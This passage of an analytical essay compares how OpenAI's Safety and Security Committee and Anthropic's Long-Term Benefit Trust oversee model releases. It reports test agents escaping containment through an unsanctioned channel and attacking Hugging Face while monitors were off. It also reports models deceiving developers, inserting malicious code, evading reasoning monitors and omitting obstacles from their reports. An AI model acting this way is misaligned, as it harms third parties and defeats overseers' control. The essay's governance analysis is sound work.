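Sutskever soon said he regretted his part in the dismissal, according to Fortune (2023). On Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Altman and Brockman did not immediately return to it, so D'Angelo was the only one of the six who stayed. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Summers, a former US treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer.

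### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed a committee that hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including members of the previous board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the full report.

WilmerHale found that the directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him. Their decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", nor out of concerns about the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm concluded that the directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct did not require it. It also found that they had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry, and without warning the people most affected or giving Altman a chance to respond.

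Toner and McCauley continued to defend Altman's dismissal, including in an article for The Economist in May 2024. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept this account. They quoted WilmerHale's finding on product safety and added that, in six months of almost daily contact with the company, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming".

Testifying two years later, the former directors still gave loss of trust as their reason for removing Altman. Toner cited his lack of honesty and candour and his resistance to board oversight. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." But Toner also testified that Altman had not fully and candidly informed the board about the safety risks of OpenAI's products.

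WilmerHale could be right that no dangerous product prompted the dismissal, and the directors could also be right that they couldn't oversee safety if they couldn't believe their chief executive. Mowshowitz, who thinks the board was justified in dismissing Altman, also rejects the popular story that the dispute was about AI safety.

Taylor and Summers had no part in the earlier disputes, which made them more neutral than either side. But they joined the board under an agreement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he should be removed would have restarted the crisis. Without the full report, outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed the directors' complaints about safety information.

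### Members, information and power

The board's makeup almost certainly affected the vote to dismiss Altman. Four of the six directors voted to remove him, the smallest possible majority. If a firm supporter of Altman had held any one of those four seats, the vote would have been tied and he would have stayed.

If all nine directors had still been on the board, the four who voted to dismiss Altman would have needed one more vote. If each of the three who had left had a 20% chance of joining them, independently of the others, the chance of getting that vote would have been 49%. The departures therefore made the dismissal more likely, but a full board might still have voted for it, especially since Zilis, one of the three, had her own doubts about Altman.

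The dismissal may also have failed because the board had the wrong members. Directors who had handled a crisis at a large company might have secured Murati's support, warned Microsoft and prepared a public explanation before they acted. They might also have investigated first and decided not to dismiss Altman. Business experience alone wouldn't have been enough, since D'Angelo was a chief executive and voted to dismiss him with the others.

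A lack of information better explains why the directors had so little influence over releases. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure could work only if its leaders kept the board informed. By the logic of Adams and Ferreira's model, filling the empty seats with more sceptical members might have led Altman to tell the board even less. A director with Toner's interest in safety could catch an error about the approval of GPT-4 enhancements, but only after someone had told the board about the enhancements.

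The directors could have responded with a narrower rule, such as one requiring written notice of every launch and direct access to the Deployment Safety Board's decisions. If Altman had then broken the rule, they could have given the staff a specific reason for dismissing him. He might also have followed it, and the board could have begun to influence releases without dismissing anyone.

The third explanation is that the board's legal power couldn't stop people from leaving. WilmerHale confirmed that the directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make employees work for his successor or prevent Microsoft from hiring them. Another set of directors would have faced the same threat. This explains the reversal better than the directors' inexperience does, although their silence made it easier for Altman to win over the staff.

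The dismissal tested the board's most disruptive power but not its power over a single release, and the board might have had more success delaying a model. Employees who would resign over the unexplained loss of a popular leader might accept another month of testing, particularly if safety staff had asked for it. Microsoft would also have had less reason to set up a rival laboratory over one late product.

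### A board with less safety experience

In March 2024 the new board declared full confidence in Altman and made him a director again. It also added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. These directors knew a lot about running and regulating large organisations. Campbell testified that she worried the replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the members who had left.

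D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in November and sat on the board that unanimously backed him in March. The review may have changed his mind, or he may have decided that a second attempt would destroy the company. Either way, his position reversed within four months, so a director's background is not enough to predict a vote.

The board gained formal power over releases even as it lost safety experience. In December 2023 OpenAI gave the board an explicit right to reverse management's safety decisions and said the Safety Advisory Group would send its reports to the board and management at the same time, as ETV Bharat reported. On paper, these changes fixed much of what Toner had complained about.

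The following spring, some safety staff felt pressured to rush the testing of a new model, GPT-4o, according to the Sun Journal, although OpenAI said its preparedness team had the full support of top executives. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May. Leike said management had not given the team the resources it had promised, and OpenAI then disbanded the team (Fortune, 2024).

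The loss of directors who cared about safety may not explain these events. The ChatGPT launch and the Indian test happened while Toner and McCauley were on the board, and neither was able to prevent them. The new directors also arrived because Altman had won, and that victory would have strengthened his position whoever held the seats.

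## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since 2024

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, two weeks after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Its first members were Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. Because Altman was also chief executive, he was helping to oversee his own release decisions.

New directors Paul Nakasone and Zico Kolter joined the committee in June and August 2024. That September, Altman and Taylor left it and Kolter became chair. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that the reorganized committee had the authority to delay launches over safety concerns. The committee still had four members in November 2025, and Paul Christiano joined it in September 2026.

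| Member | Background | Most relevant expertise | Seat on the company's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Head of Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department | Machine learning | Observer |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general who led US Cyber Command | Cybersecurity | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Running a technology company | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Law | Yes |
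| Paul Christiano (from September 2026) | Alignment researcher and US government adviser | Technical AI safety, testing models | Observer |

Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop the standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced models. He will keep that job but recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusals apply only to his government work, so he can still act on any OpenAI release.

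He has much closer past ties to OpenAI than Kolter, who attended its launch party. His four years on the staff probably help him understand safety reports, but may make it harder for him to oppose former colleagues. D'Angelo has a commercial tie, because Quora's chatbot service is a major OpenAI customer. But he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, so the tie hasn't always kept him on management's side.

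The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company and appoints its directors. Before Christiano arrived, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten, including Altman, Taylor and D'Angelo, as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The Foundation can remove a company director who neglects safety, but because the two boards overlap so much, the Foundation's directors would mostly be judging themselves.

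### The agreements with California and Delaware

The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent about a year reviewing OpenAI's plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. In October 2025 they agreed not to object, in return for a list of commitments.

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms that the SSC oversees how the whole group develops and deploys models. The committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if the model is within the risk thresholds in OpenAI's rules. The agreement also calls for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Committee members, like directors, may consider only OpenAI's mission on such matters.

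These powers are binding, at least on paper, and they leave members a lot of discretion. The committee can stop a model even if it has passed every written test, and how often it does so may depend on who its members are.

The agreement sets few conditions on who those members are. The chair has to be a Foundation director who isn't on the company's board, and Kolter had to be chair when the restructuring took effect. The agreement doesn't require members to have any particular expertise, fix their number or give a voting rule. It wouldn't prevent Altman from rejoining the committee, although the board's September 2024 resolution, which OpenAI had not published two years later, might. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before making a material change to the committee's authority, but doesn't need the attorney general's consent.

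The missing voting rule could matter as much as the choice of members. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four members each object to a release with probability 0.2, and that a sceptic who objects with probability 0.8 joins them. If a majority must object to stop a release, adding the sceptic raises the chance of stopping it from 2.7% to 15.0%. But an approval right might mean that a majority must vote in favour. A 2–2 tie would then stop a release on a committee of four, while a committee of five would need three objections, so adding the sceptic would lower the chance of stopping it from 18.1% to 15.0%.

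Kolter can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He also receives the information that board regularly gets, plus anything else it gets about safety and security. This corrects one weakness of the 2023 board, whose directors sometimes learned about launches from outsiders. But these rights don't entitle him to hear about problems that managers don't report to the company's board.

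The Foundation can also ask the company for staff, research and access to models, free of charge. If they disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) mentions access to the company's employees. A committee that used these rights fully could question safety staff directly and run its own tests.

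Both states also wanted less overlap between the boards, and required at least one Foundation director besides Kolter to be off the company's board by late October 2026. Christiano joined the Foundation's board about seven weeks before that deadline, and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment seems to satisfy Delaware's summary, which asks only for two Foundation directors who aren't on the company's board. California's text refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit), which, read strictly, could mean someone who was already on the nonprofit's board in 2025.

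### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter wouldn't tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release. Six months later, as a witness in Musk's lawsuit, he testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said the committee had also asked on many other occasions for more information or data before its final review, which delayed the model too. He said management had not pushed back.

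This is the best evidence that the committee has changed release decisions. It also weakens a criticism by Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the company.

It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the committee's makeup. Kolter didn't name the models, and outsiders don't know which member first asked for a delay or whether the others needed persuading. His expertise may have mattered most in the requests for data, but a lawyer can also notice that a report is late. The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret, because managers may have respected the committee's judgement, or the committee may have asked only for delays that caused managers little trouble.

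### The attack on Hugging Face

The committee's oversight of internal testing became an issue in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents, copies of the models working on separate tasks, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they weren't supposed to have. Around 700 of them took part in the attack.

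OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to stop this. Agents had been using an internal message board since 12 May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI's monitors, which read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests.

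Nobody has said publicly whether the SSC knew about any of this before the attack. If it didn't, having alignment researchers on the committee instead of bankers would have helped only if the researchers had thought to ask for reports on containment failures. If it did know, its members' judgement matters much more. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the review of the incident, which outside advisers also worked on.

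It is also unclear which decisions the committee's approval right covers. The committee can clearly halt a release, but the Hugging Face attack came from a model OpenAI was still testing. California's agreement covers development as well as deployment, but Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security decision.

### Who slowed Astra, and who released it

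OpenAI made several decisions about training and releasing models in the months around Christiano's arrival:

| Date in 2026 | Decision or event | Main evidence OpenAI cited |
|---|---|---|
| July to August | Pauses some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
| 7 August | Slows Astra's development | Cybersecurity tests and expert assessments |
| 28 August | Restarts its largest training run | New safety and security requirements in place |
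| 3 September | Releases GPT-6 Astra | Stronger safeguards and better alignment results |
| 9 September | Christiano announces he is joining the board | |
| Late September | Withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests |
| Mid-November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Alignment results mostly level with GPT-6 Astra's |

OpenAI announced the first slowdown specific to Astra on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. The company said it had concluded the night before, based on expert assessments and tests over the previous few days, that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release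 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already required stronger safeguards for a model this capable. Once staff thought Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, almost any leadership that followed the rules would have slowed it down. The decision is therefore poor evidence on whether the SSC's makeup affects what it decides, even if the committee was closely involved.

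OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown. After the Hugging Face attack, the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, on its latest models. It later kept its largest run on hold while it collected more evidence from smaller ones. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

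Releasing Astra took more judgement. In addition to the refusal tests, OpenAI set traps based on the Hugging Face attack to see whether a model would target the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own coding work, Astra also triggered roughly half as many alerts for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The directors would have had to weigh these results against Astra's greater ability to evade the monitors that read its reasoning.

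OpenAI's four posts about Astra between 7 August and 3 September mostly use "we" and never name the person or body that made these decisions. Under the company's 2025 rules, the decisions belonged to Altman or a delegate, subject to the SSC's review. Kolter's mention of a "final review" suggests that the committee normally looks at a model before launch. It probably reviewed Astra too and allowed its release, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it asked for changes first. The reports about GPT-6.1 Astra also don't show whether the committee asked OpenAI to withhold that model or was only told of the decision.

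### Before and after Christiano's arrival

Six days before Christiano's announcement, OpenAI released a model with Critical cyber capabilities that was harder to monitor than the one before it. Less than three weeks after the announcement, the company withheld a model because of poor alignment results. This timing alone does not show that the new member made the committee stricter.

But GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on OpenAI's alignment tests, while GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on them. The old committee might also have released the first and withheld the second.

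OpenAI was also becoming more cautious before Christiano arrived. The Hugging Face attack had led it to pause training, and 394 of its employees had signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*. The UK's AI Security Institute published worrying results about GPT-6 Astra on the same day that the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 became public. Any of these pressures could have made managers more willing to withhold a model, and the same caution may have led the board to appoint Christiano.

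The agreements with the attorneys general are close to a natural experiment, because they required the Foundation to have, by a fixed date, another director who wasn't on the company's board. But the Foundation could have complied by taking an existing director off the company's board or by appointing another banker. The deadline may explain why someone joined in the autumn of 2026, but not why the board chose an alignment researcher and put him on the SSC. That choice may reflect how much the directors already worried about safety.

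Three releases are also too few to reveal a pattern. If OpenAI had a 20% chance of withholding each model, independent of its other decisions and of who sat on the committee, it would have a 36% chance of withholding at least one of the first two models after any given date.

It is unclear even when his influence could have begun. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited group of organisations would get the model first and that paying customers would follow "in the coming days". Part of the rollout may therefore have overlapped with his arrival, although OpenAI had already judged the safeguards sufficient on 1 September.

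On 9 September, the day of his announcement, OpenAI also revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, adding a warning that an absence of observed failures didn't prove the model was reliable in every setting. An alignment researcher on the board might well have asked for that warning, but staff could equally have written it before he had attended a meeting, so the timing alone doesn't show that he influenced it.

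GPT-6.2 Astra makes the comparison even harder. By OpenAI's account, it took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. OpenAI launched the model, so the committee did not ultimately stop it. Christiano might have supported the release, opposed it and lost, or won changes that made the model safe enough to support.

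Better evidence would have to come from inside the committee. If its minutes showed that Christiano had asked for a test nobody else had thought of, and that the result delayed a launch, that would clearly show the effect of his expertise. A 3–2 vote with Christiano in the majority would also show that his vote was decisive, although another new member might have voted the same way. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish when and how the committee has required safeguards or delayed a model.

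### What reaches the committee

The SSC's members are part-time directors, so what they know about a model depends on the people who prepare their evidence. Some of those people worked on OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in late July 2026. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeats this report and argues that no single team now has a complete view of those risks.

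OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded its preparedness team, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, so they disagree mainly about whether this still counts as a preparedness team.

The change could matter to the SSC if a danger spans subjects that different groups handle. One group might report that a model can break into well-protected systems, and another that it can hide its reasoning from monitors. Someone has to notice that these abilities are more dangerous together. Jain or a technically trained committee member could notice this, but only if both findings reach them.

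Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. Asked at the Musk trial whether the Foundation had staff for safety research, Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A committee without staff has to rely on tests that the company designed, ran and summarised.

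Outside tests can produce different results from a company's own. Jackson reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and slipped malicious code into open-source projects. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. These results came out more than three weeks after OpenAI launched Astra as its best-aligned model. A committee that saw only the company's results before launch would have had good reason to approve Astra, however expert or independent its members were.

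Altman promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access to OpenAI, similar to an employee's. These evaluators could give the SSC evidence that managers hadn't selected, provided they could report to it without going through management.

A dispute soon arose over part of this work. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, and Wang had helped lead a programme on how to argue that a model is safe.

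Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking a story about Astra's design to the press. They argued that they had followed the norms of the time, and that the rules for working with outsiders were changing during the Hugging Face investigation. They wrote that Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email through access to an executive's account that she had already asked the IT department to remove, and that she reported it within minutes.

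The dismissed employees warned that their firing would make others afraid to raise concerns. They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise about outside evaluators, to stop making models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without seeing the policies and the evidence. Both could be partly right, since a company can have a clear written rule that its staff had stopped following in emergencies.

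For the SSC, the effect on the remaining staff may matter more than who was right. According to the letter, Balesni had discussed the work on monitoring with board members as well as executives. Employees who see a colleague lose a job after such conversations may assume the conversations were the reason, even if they weren't. They might then stop talking to directors, and the committee would learn less than before, however good its members were. The committee could reduce this risk by telling staff that they may write to it directly, and by reviewing any dismissal of someone who had done so.

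### Opposing views of the appointment

Taylor, who chairs both boards, welcomed Christiano's technical judgement and government experience. The OpenAI Foundation called Christiano an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate and said its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) was far more pessimistic about the industry than the people companies usually invite onto their boards. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He didn't think AI companies, including OpenAI, were on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that he was joining because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism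 of the company's safety practices.

Some AI safety researchers were disappointed that Christiano took the seat. One, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, argued that such ties had led safety researchers to act with less integrity, and that by accepting the seat Christiano was in effect agreeing not to speak frankly about AI companies. Critics also pointed out that he had left OpenAI in 2021 under a non-disparagement agreement he had not publicly mentioned. Christiano confirmed signing the company's standard agreement but disputed a critic's analysis of what it meant. He also said he owned no OpenAI shares.

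Others thought it reasonable for some researchers to give up some freedom to speak publicly in order to influence a powerful institution from the inside, as long as other researchers stayed independent. Some who distrusted OpenAI still trusted Christiano to resign and explain why if the committee proved useless. The SSC's proceedings are confidential, so unless OpenAI publishes more about them, the public may learn of Christiano's dissent only if he resigns.

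Another objection would apply to any new member. A committee that mainly reviews launches could act too late, because much of the danger may come from training powerful models and using them inside the company. Christiano himself fears that AI systems could soon take over AI research and improve very quickly, and much of that could happen before OpenAI had anything to release.

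## Anthropic's trust, and release oversight at other developers

In 2023, before he joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Paul Christiano became one of the first five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. The Trust chooses directors rather than reviewing launches as the committee does, on the theory that a board with different members will make better decisions.

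### Special shares and a growing number of seats

Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust into its investment documents in 2021 and spent the next two years revising the legal structure. In 2023 it amended its charter to create the Trust's special shares, called Class T stock.

The number of directors the Trust could elect rose in steps that depended on dates and on how much money Anthropic had raised. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance and written by the company's outside lawyers, describes a board of five on which the Trust would elect one director, then two, then three. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. The Trust now fills four of the board's seven seats.

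The Trust also gets advance notice of some major actions. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. Notice gives the trustees time to press their directors to object, or to replace those directors, but it doesn't give them a veto.

According to Anthropic (2026), existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company has some say in who oversees it. Quartz reported that the trustees are paid only for their time and service, so they gain nothing from a profitable launch.

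A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" because the structure was an experiment and might need repair. The required majority rises as the Trust gains seats.

### Who the trustees have been

By October 2026 only one of the first five trustees, Neil Buddy Shah, was still serving.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
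|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | 2023 | |
| Kanika Bahl | Global health and development | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Effective altruism organisations | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organisation | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Technical AI safety | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | 2025 | |
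| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law; former California Supreme Court judge | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics; former head of the US Federal Reserve | July 2026 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics | October 2026 | |

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, recounts that Matheny left the trust to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work and that Christiano left to lead AI safety at a US government institute. None of the trustees who joined after Christiano left came from technical AI safety research. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, still lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the company intends trustees to have.

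Anthropic explains the wider mix by saying that advanced AI will affect global health, international security and society as a whole. Some of the newer trustees also have knowledge relevant to oversight. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve, which supervises banks, through the 2008 financial crisis. Stubbs has advised the US government on defence technology and, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, has written about how to keep AI-assisted research reproducible. But trustees mostly choose board members, and a trustee with no background in AI safety may find it hard to tell whether a candidate could spot the weakness in a safety report.

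Cuéllar's departure exposed a gap in the rules on financial interest. About seven months after joining the Trust, he resigned to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes for a senior post at the company stands to gain from pleasing its managers, even without owning shares. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two before accepting such a post would reduce the temptation.

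### The directors they chose

While Bahl and Robinson were trustees, the Trust appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. It later appointed Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, a physician who runs the drug company Novartis. Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment gave Trust-appointed directors a majority on the board.

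These four appointments are a small test of whether the trustees' own makeup matters. The trustees changed a good deal between the first appointment and the last, but the earlier and later groups both chose experienced leaders of large organisations, and neither chose an AI safety researcher. However, Christiano, an alignment researcher, left at about the time Kreps joined, so nobody knows whom the Trust would have chosen later if he had stayed.

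The majority didn't last. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and in October loops reported that the Trust had not yet replaced him:

| Seat in early October 2026 | Who elected the director |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei, president | Common stockholders |
| Yasmin Razavi, investor | Preferred stockholders |
| Reed Hastings | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | The Trust |
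| Vas Narasimhan | The Trust |
| Vacant | The Trust |

This left three directors on each side, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. Suppose the three directors the Trust didn't choose all support a launch, and each of the Trust's directors objects with probability 0.8, independently of the others. With four Trust directors, all of them must object to stop the launch, which happens 41% of the time. If one of the four objects with probability only 0.2, that falls to 10%. With three Trust directors and a chief executive who wants to launch, the chance of stopping it is zero. The trustees could have filled the seat, so they gave up this influence themselves, at least for a few months.

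Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names its members as Narasimhan and Liddell, both appointed to the board by the Trust. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows how a company decides whether a product is safe enough to sell. He did that work for the company seeking approval, and he once chaired the American drug industry's trade association. Neither man is an AI researcher, whereas OpenAI's committee includes two AI researchers.

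Anthropic's committee members are chosen by people with no stake in the company, but probably depend more than OpenAI's on staff to explain what the tests mean. OpenAI's committee includes members who can question the tests themselves, but most of the directors behind it also sit on the company's board. In Adams and Ferreira's model, independence helps only if directors also learn the facts, so Anthropic's independence and OpenAI's expertise would each be more useful if combined with the other.

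### Who can overrule the Trust

Critics doubted the Trust's power from early on. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust. The agreement governing the Trust was secret, so outsiders couldn't check how large a majority stockholders would need. The paper also noted that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

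Anthropic filed the agreement with its S-1 on 26 October 2026, which answered the complaint about secrecy. The filing also showed that, just before the share sale, a company owned by the seven co-founders would receive a single Class F share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Employees other than the founders would receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters.

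Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, apparently through a formal vote. OpenAI's employees had no vote in 2023, but they helped to reverse the board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's public investors can't overrule the Trust alone, which protects it from the people most likely to want faster sales. Its survival depends instead on the founders, whose launches its directors are supposed to check.

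Outside shareholders would also find it hard to make the trustees do their job. To enforce the agreement, they must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, that stake could cost as much as $150 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' entity have separate rights to enforce the agreement, but they are largely the parties it is meant to bind.

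Anthropic's filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and they may well be more cautious than ordinary investors. If so, the Trust matters most after they leave. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have gone, but thinks it looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. Kevin Frazier, a law professor interviewed in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He added that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

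### What the Trust has changed about releases

Anthropic's safety policy, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. According to the S-1, a specialist team also tests each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. Depending on the results, the company may delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it. The board's committee helps oversee this work, but Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for managers to defer to the board.

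The trustees do have a direct say in one situation, when Anthropic wants to proceed with a model mainly because it would add relatively little to the danger other companies' systems already create. Sharma notes that both the board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the company's Risk Report.

This power could become important. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic won't slow its development alone because it thinks doing so would achieve little unless the whole industry joined in. A company that believes this may often be tempted to justify a release by pointing to its competitors. The trustees would then have to judge how dangerous those competitors' models are and how much difference one more would make. Fontaine's knowledge of foreign governments might help with part of that question, but the rest is technical, so the lack of an AI safety researcher among the trustees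 could directly affect a release. Managers also write the report, and much may depend on who decides whether it relies on the argument about competitors heavily enough to need the Trust's approval.

There is no public record of the Trust, or a director it chose, delaying, restricting or stopping a model. It is also not publicly known whether the trustees asked for the right to approve Risk Reports or management offered it. The trustees may have influenced launches in private, since they advise the company's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks.

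Comparing Anthropic's releases before and after the Trust gained its majority wouldn't settle the matter either. The majority lasted only until Kreps resigned in May, and the company's models, competitors and finances were changing quickly at the same time.

One trustee probably has little effect on any single launch, because the effect depends on who gets a board seat and how that director votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replacing one trustee has a 30% chance of changing who gets a board seat, that the new director would vote differently on 20% of launches, and that a different vote would change the outcome 10% of the time. Replacing the trustee would then change the outcome of 0.6% of launches. Trustees could have a much larger effect by choosing directors who replace the chief executive or make managers expect harder questions, because that would influence every later launch.

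The structure may soon come under financial pressure. Sharma suggests that boards ask what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch, decide in advance who can override a pause, and set penalties for managers who ignore one. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, which should make a delay of a few months affordable. But it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, and its shares have traded publicly since 19 November, so investors will see at once if a late model causes it to miss its revenue target.

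### Grading twelve companies' written rules

Outsiders comparing Anthropic with other developers have to rely mostly on the companies' own documents. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of the twelve companies that had done so in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management.

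The assessment used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it never mentioned the subject, 25% if it partly addressed it and 75% if it addressed it well. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria were divided into four equally weighted groups. Anthropic scored 26% for finding risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for reducing them and 49% for governing the company's decisions. Its overall score of 34% was the highest of the twelve frameworks, and the median was 18%.

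| Company | Overall score | Governance score | What the evaluation found about decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | A Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployments |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | A detailed role for the staff group that advises leaders |
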